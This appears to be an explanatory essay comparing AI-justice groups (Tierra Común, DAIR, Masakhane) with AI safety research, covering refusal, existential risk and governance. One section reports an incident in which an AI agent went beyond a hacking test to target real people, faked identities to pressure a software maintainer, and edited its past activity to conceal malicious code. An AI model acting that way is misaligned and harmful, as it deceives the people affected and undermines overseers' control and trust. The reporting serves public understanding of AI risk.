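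Some people at the Rio meeting thought an index was the wrong tool. They said it can oversimplify, and that global metrics may miss the local context and distort the result. They also questioned whether AI was inevitable and deserved such a central place in solving social problems. This second objection is more fundamental, because it is unclear how a government could earn credit on an index of responsible AI for considering a system and deciding to manage without it.

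Grossman and Guerrero want a method that is "global in scope but local in relevance" and does not prescribe how each region should proceed. They point to the index's 19 separate areas, its local researchers and its evidence, which anyone can download and reuse. This is a good answer for readers who open the data, since a Chilean union can look up labour protection and ignore the total score. It does less to address the ranking, which ministers and newspapers are likely to quote. The prologue also presents the Rio discussions as a chance to improve the index, and GIRAI is among the supporters named in the report that published the criticism.

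GIRAI therefore took part in and helped support a meeting that Tierra Común co-organised, which is one instance of joint work. Ricaurte also appears to have advised the index, judging by the expert committees listed in her biography for AMW (2024), a data-management workshop. Research ICT Africa has a more distant link, through the index, and nobody represented the think tank in Rio.

### DAIR and the June 2024 meeting

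The DAIR Institute started with about $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford and MacArthur. It treats people affected by AI as researchers, not only as subjects. Its early fellows included a former Amazon delivery driver and an advocate for refugees. In the Data Workers' Inquiry, which DAIR runs with partners in Berlin, data labelers and content moderators investigate their own workplaces and decide how to present what they find. They can notice things an outside academic would struggle to see, such as how a supervisor enforces a quota, but a small group of volunteers cannot show how common those conditions are.

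DAIR's people also build technology. Raesetja Sefala used satellite images to map South African townships, which official statistics often group with wealthier suburbs, so that researchers could study how apartheid's boundaries persist. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, another fellow, co-founded Lesan, a company that makes translation software for Ethiopian and Eritrean languages.

On 6 June 2024 Gebru attended a debate that Coding Rights organised with DAIR, MediaLab.UFRJ, LAVITS and Instituto da Hora, a Brazilian technology institute. The panel included a state legislator from Rio involved in an initiative to ban facial recognition in public security, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, and officials from Brazil's racial equality ministry and the presidency. The organisers later sent recommendations to the T20, the group of think tanks that advises the G20.

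The main proposal was to replace a few very large models with many small ones. Local organisations would each build for people they know, using small, carefully chosen datasets, and would form a federation. For translation, a shared interface could give users access to many languages while each organisation maintained its own. The organisers argued that this needs direct investment, because Big Tech's claim to have one model for everything drives money away from smaller local companies. They also wanted public funding for university research, payment for people whose work companies use, and community-collected data on issues such as sanitation and police killings.

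The recommendations state flatly that smaller models and smaller curated datasets "work better". This is wrong as a general claim, since the most capable general-purpose models are very large. It is more plausible for a narrow task in a language that big companies neglect, and Masakhane's results support choosing data carefully. But the case for federation does not depend on the claim, because a community might reasonably accept a somewhat worse translator that it controls and can correct.

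The organisers wanted companies to prove that they are not stealing data or doing harm, rather than leave regulators to assess the risk. Medicines are already regulated in roughly this way, since makers must provide evidence before they can sell them. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses to test, so a regulator would have to decide which harms the company must rule out. The recommendations also say that "Not all technology shall exist", and that whether to develop a technology at all should be open to discussion.

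Tierra Común was not among the organisers, and Coding Rights identifies none of the speakers as a member. The connections are indirect. Fernanda Bruno of MediaLab.UFRJ helped to moderate the debate and two months later worked with Tierra Común on the larger Rio meeting, and Peña sits on the advisory board of LAVITS. Milagros Miceli, who leads the Data Workers' Inquiry, has a closer tie to Tierra Común through Julian Posada, whom Acevedo and colleagues list among its "members and allies". She and Posada published an article in 2022 asking why researchers talk about bias in training data when they mean power, and Ricaurte and her co-authors cite it in their foreword to the Rio report. DAIR and Tierra Común thus share ideas and a few personal contacts, but not an institutional partnership.

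### The right to refuse

In Rio, Ricaurte proposed two questions to ask before adopting any technical solution. Is technology the most appropriate way to deal with the problem, and if so, does it have to be proprietary? SOF+IA does reasonably well on both. Feminist groups in Chile were already helping women who had been attacked online but had more cases than they could handle, and the developers planned to use open-source tools. A hotline with more staff might still have been better. The questions are useful because they prompt developers to consider that option before anyone has written code.

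Ricaurte bases refusal on autonomy, arguing that communities should decide which technologies they want, if any, and how they want them. The right to refuse in the Rio principles follows from this, and the participants' clearest example was facial recognition. A Brazilian network of public-security observatories traced the country's first facial-recognition arrest to the 2019 Carnival in Salvador, and police use then spread quickly. People walking down a street can't opt out of a camera, so refusal here has to be collective, through a ban. An individual right to refuse makes more sense when software assesses someone's claim for a benefit, but only if a human official will handle the claim on equal terms, because otherwise anyone who refuses will lose the benefit.

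The builders are concerned with people who want a tool and cannot get one. A right to refuse can stop a system that a government or company wants to impose, but it does not help these people. When speech recognition or translation software leaves out a language, its speakers have no choice to make about using it in that language. They must use English, French or Portuguese instead, or accept a poor version that someone else made. Staying away also gives them little protection, because companies can still collect text in their language that is already online.

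Few of these groups hold only one position. Ricaurte defends refusal and funds prototypes, and the June 2024 recommendations call for new models and also say that some technology should not exist. The groups differ more over what to do when they can build only with a company's money, models or servers. Ricaurte's second question counts against Masakhane's grant from Google, but waiting for public money could leave speakers without tools for years. Her own network faces the same problem. She told the Institute of Network Cultures that it can work on software and applications but not yet on computing capacity or cables, and that she would like the state to pay for community innovation outside the market.

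## Where the AI-justice current and AI safety research disagree

A community can refuse an AI system only if someone can keep it out or switch it off. AI safety researchers worry that people could lose this ability as systems become more capable. The extreme form of this worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many people in the AI-justice movement think the worry about losing control mainly helps the companies building AI systems.

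Tierra Común has no documented position as a network on existential risk. The justice arguments below come from people at the 2024 Rio meeting, from Couldry and Mejias's own writing, and from DAIR's Timnit Gebru and her co-author Émile Torres. Derechos Digitales or fAIr may well not share Gebru's view of the safety field.

### The case for AI justice

Participants in Rio objected to two popular ways of talking about AI. Mendes calls one apocalyptic and the other "technochauvinist", meaning that it assumes technology can solve every social problem. She writes that neither leaves room for imagining other kinds of technology. If AI is about to save or destroy humanity, the urgent question is what the most powerful systems will do, and it hardly seems worth asking whether a particular town needs AI at all.

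Fernanda Bruno of MediaLab.UFRJ told the meeting that AI hijacks the future. Algorithmic systems make "performative" predictions, which help to bring about what they predict. For example, if software forecasts crime in a neighbourhood and the police send more officers there, those officers will probably record more crime. Bruno added that stories about AI distract everyone from the present with futurology. Her complaint applies to companies' promises as much as to warnings of disaster.

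*Data Grab* (2024), Mejias and Couldry's popular account of the data colonialism thesis, argues that the danger lies in ownership. By this reasoning, an AI system that does exactly what its owner wants can already do great harm to everyone else.

Gebru and the philosopher Torres criticise the safety field itself. As Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, their 2024 paper argues that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do almost any intellectual task. The movements are transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials spell TESCREAL. Gebru and Torres trace them back, through transhumanism, to twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that its discriminatory attitudes and obsession with IQ survive in them. The same prominent people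 predict utopia if AGI goes well and doom if it does not, and billionaires have given these causes tens of billions of dollars.

Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system properly only if they know what it is for, so they cannot properly test AGI, which is supposed to do everything. They say attempts to build it use up resources and harm workers and users, while the language of safety lets companies present themselves as humanity's guardians. They want researchers to build systems with a definite purpose instead.

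Even if Gebru and Torres are right about where the ideas came from, that cannot settle whether advanced AI is dangerous, because the engineering argument does not depend on that history. They themselves accept that many people working on AGI do not hold TESCREAL beliefs, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

### The case for AI safety

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a regular review of the evidence. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It covers loss of control, in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the report describes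 experts as disagreeing widely about how likely this is, and some call it implausible.

AI safety researchers argue that societies usually correct their mistakes after seeing the harm, but might be unable to do so after losing control of a very capable AI system. They therefore want to find dangerous behaviour while people can still stop it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a hacking challenge in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

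In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive people. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

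The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Errors in some prompts also made the task seem impossible within the intended limits, although the agent misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. AISI's staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert, so this was far from a permanent loss of control.

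The model might also have thought its targets were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by running simulated versions of the test. The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The incident doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use, but it gives safety researchers evidence beyond thought experiments that the behaviour is possible.

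### Whether existential risk distracts from present harms

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. This has become one of the most common objections to AI safety, and *Big bang, low bar* disputes the editorial.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the objection to talk of existential risk into steps. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then draw effort away from present harms. But ChatGPT may have attracted the investment, which then prompted the fear of existential risk. The paper gives more weight to the complaint that technology executives can resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves.

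Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the distraction occurs in individuals. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and the third 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing and, in the later studies, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

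The existential headlines had the expected effect on views of existential risk, raising AI's perceived capability of causing it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Change in ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
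| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occurred (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed the usual threshold, with an adjusted P-value of 0.051. This fall was the only result that supported the distraction argument, and it did not recur in the third study. In that study, participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

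These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people in the United States and Britain stop caring about bias or job losses. They did not test the effects of years of coverage, and nobody in Latin America or Africa took part. Participants could also rate both kinds of risk highly, whereas a ministry with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments also don't test Bruno's version of the claim, which concerns a whole culture's preoccupation with AI's future.

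The 2026 safety report includes effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy among its risks, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, so attention to existential risk has not displaced them in that document. Safety campaigners also have a practical reason to discuss present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

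### How capable AI is

In the foreword to the Rio report, Bruno, Venturini and Ricaurte describe AI as statistical techniques for identifying patterns and predicting behaviour, and say that little in it is "intelligent" or "artificial". They are right to question "artificial", since AI depends on minerals, water, power grids and many people who label data. To question "intelligent", they cite a study of automated decisions in the public services of Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. Software that scores people for a public service can indeed be little more than a formula.

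But this is not accurate as a general description of AI in 2026. Mythos 5 pursued a goal over many steps, looked for new routes when it ran into obstacles and invented people to influence a stranger. Calling all of that statistical calculation may be correct, but it is no longer very informative about what a system can do. AI companies also now expect their models to help build better ones. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic has asked the US Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models do this. Anthropic also delayed training its own next model by six weeks, which is some evidence against a sceptic's view that the request is advertising.

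Some justice arguments become weaker as AI improves, because they assume that refusing it means giving up little and that warnings about future systems are only stories. Both assumptions depend on the technology barely working, and neither is safe now. A clinic that refuses a good diagnostic tool may lose something valuable, so the right to refuse has to rest on Ricaurte's argument from autonomy, which holds even when the tool is useful.

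The arguments about water, land, labour and consent do not depend on how capable AI systems are. A data centre needs cooling even if its models work poorly. Greater capability strengthens other justice arguments, because more accurate facial recognition makes surveillance more effective, and an employer who can automate more jobs has more power over workers.

Gebru and Torres's point about testing also looks stronger after the AISI incident. AISI's staff specialise in testing and designed the exercise themselves, yet they did not anticipate how far the agent would go. But the incident is also a reason to keep running such tests, since they can reveal specific dangers in a general-purpose system even if they may never prove it safe.

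### The system or its owners

Gebru and Torres argue that companies escape responsibility when people talk about AI systems as if they were human. The AISI incident shows why this matters, because AISI's staff decided to give the agent internet access and acknowledge that they did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. But blaming only the owners leaves out the fact that the agent deceived people without instructions to do so.

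A court can judge such decisions without determining what, if anything, the model intended. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The lawsuit holds the owner responsible for a system's behaviour, which should appeal to both the AI-justice and AI safety camps.

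They disagree more deeply about what a good outcome would be. Safety researchers want models to be aligned, which AISI (2026) defines as reliably acting as intended, including respecting the limits they have been given. The street clocks with facial-recognition cameras proposed for Recife could fully meet this definition by doing what the mayor and the contractor intended, while still keeping residents under surveillance. The 2026 safety report defines misalignment more broadly, as a system having goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. But no system can satisfy both developers and society when they want opposite things, as they sometimes can.

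Changing the owner would not remove the technical problem. A cooperative or public university running Mythos 5 under the same conditions could have had the same incident. The small translation models that Masakhane and DAIR's allies favour carry much less of this risk, mainly because they can do less.

Safety measures can also strengthen the existing owners. If governments allow only a few companies with excellent security to hold the most capable models, researchers in Nairobi or Monterrey will need those companies' permission to study them. Masakhane built some of its models by adapting one that Meta had released. Safety researchers reasonably reply that nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. The choice is therefore partly between concentrated power and wider access to dangerous capabilities, and neither side can avoid it by calling for responsible AI.

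### Who sets the agenda

Mendes reports that Latin American activists face financial and language barriers at international AI forums, and that the rules for taking part are often unclear. Companies and governments dominate the discussions, and some of the bargaining happens in private. The evidence is testimony from people who have tried to participate, and it doesn't include counts of delegates or speaking time.

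The activists have gained some access. Civil-society pressure has advanced the discussion of gender in the Global Partnership on AI, an OECD-linked initiative whose members are mostly northern countries. Ricaurte co-led a report there on gender equality and diversity.

The safety summits have included southern governments from the beginning. Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the Bletchley declaration. For the 2026 safety report, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, although the independent experts had full control of the content. But a government's nominee does not necessarily speak for the people who fought a data centre in Cerrillos. The Rio report lists forums that Latin American groups might try to influence, from the G20 and BRICS to the World Trade Organization, but omits the AI safety summits, two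 of which had already taken place.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit from 16 to 20 February 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the first opportunity for Global South leadership on AI governance. But Brazil had already held the G20 presidency in 2024, which the Rio participants had hoped to use. A southern host can shape the programme, but one cannot infer from the location alone who spoke or who paid for travel. Ricaurte's colleagues could not afford flights within Latin America in 2019, so a summit in Delhi might be no easier to reach than one in London.

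Access to evidence is also unequal. AISI could investigate Mythos 5 because the institute is a trusted testing partner with permission to switch off developers' filters. Groups without such access mostly have to rely on what AISI and the companies publish.

### Common ground, with little contact

Both currents support precaution. The Rio principles include it, and participants wanted regulation based on risk and prevention, especially for predictive systems that can seriously affect people's lives. Anthropic proposes waiting as a precaution but assumes that development will continue afterwards, whereas for the Rio participants precaution could end in permanent refusal.

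They also agree that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. AISI plans an independent review of its incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Linford reports that outside evaluators are moving inside OpenAI. The Rio participants wanted civil society to monitor AI and investigate who finances it. Technical evaluators can discover that an agent deceives people, but they are unlikely to notice that a data labeler is underpaid or that a neighbourhood is short of water. DAIR's worker-researchers are more likely to notice such problems and less likely to detect a deceptive agent.

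Each side would also prohibit some uses of AI. The Rio participants wanted to ban algorithmic systems from capturing psychic and emotional data, and some of them campaign against police facial recognition. Safety researchers are more concerned with capabilities such as hacking, which developers try to block with filters. People on both sides worry about concentration of power. DAIR objects to the power that AI companies already have, while some safety researchers study how a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a country.

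*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers a way to connect the two agendas by arguing that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of information would struggle to respond to a pandemic. Justice groups might dislike having to justify their concern about present harms by linking them to a future catastrophe, since surveillance of poor women in Salta is wrong even if it endangers nobody else. But the argument gives safety researchers a reason to support work on present harms that they might otherwise leave to others.

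AI safety also has organisations in the Global South, including the ILINA Program in Nairobi, AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town and the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub. None has documented joint work with Tierra Común. The most direct exchange so far has been in print, between Gebru and Torres and critics such as Brennan. The Global Index on Responsible AI could be a more practical meeting point. Its first edition found many gaps in the safety, security and reliability of AI systems, and its researchers already collect evidence on these alongside labour rights and gender equality.
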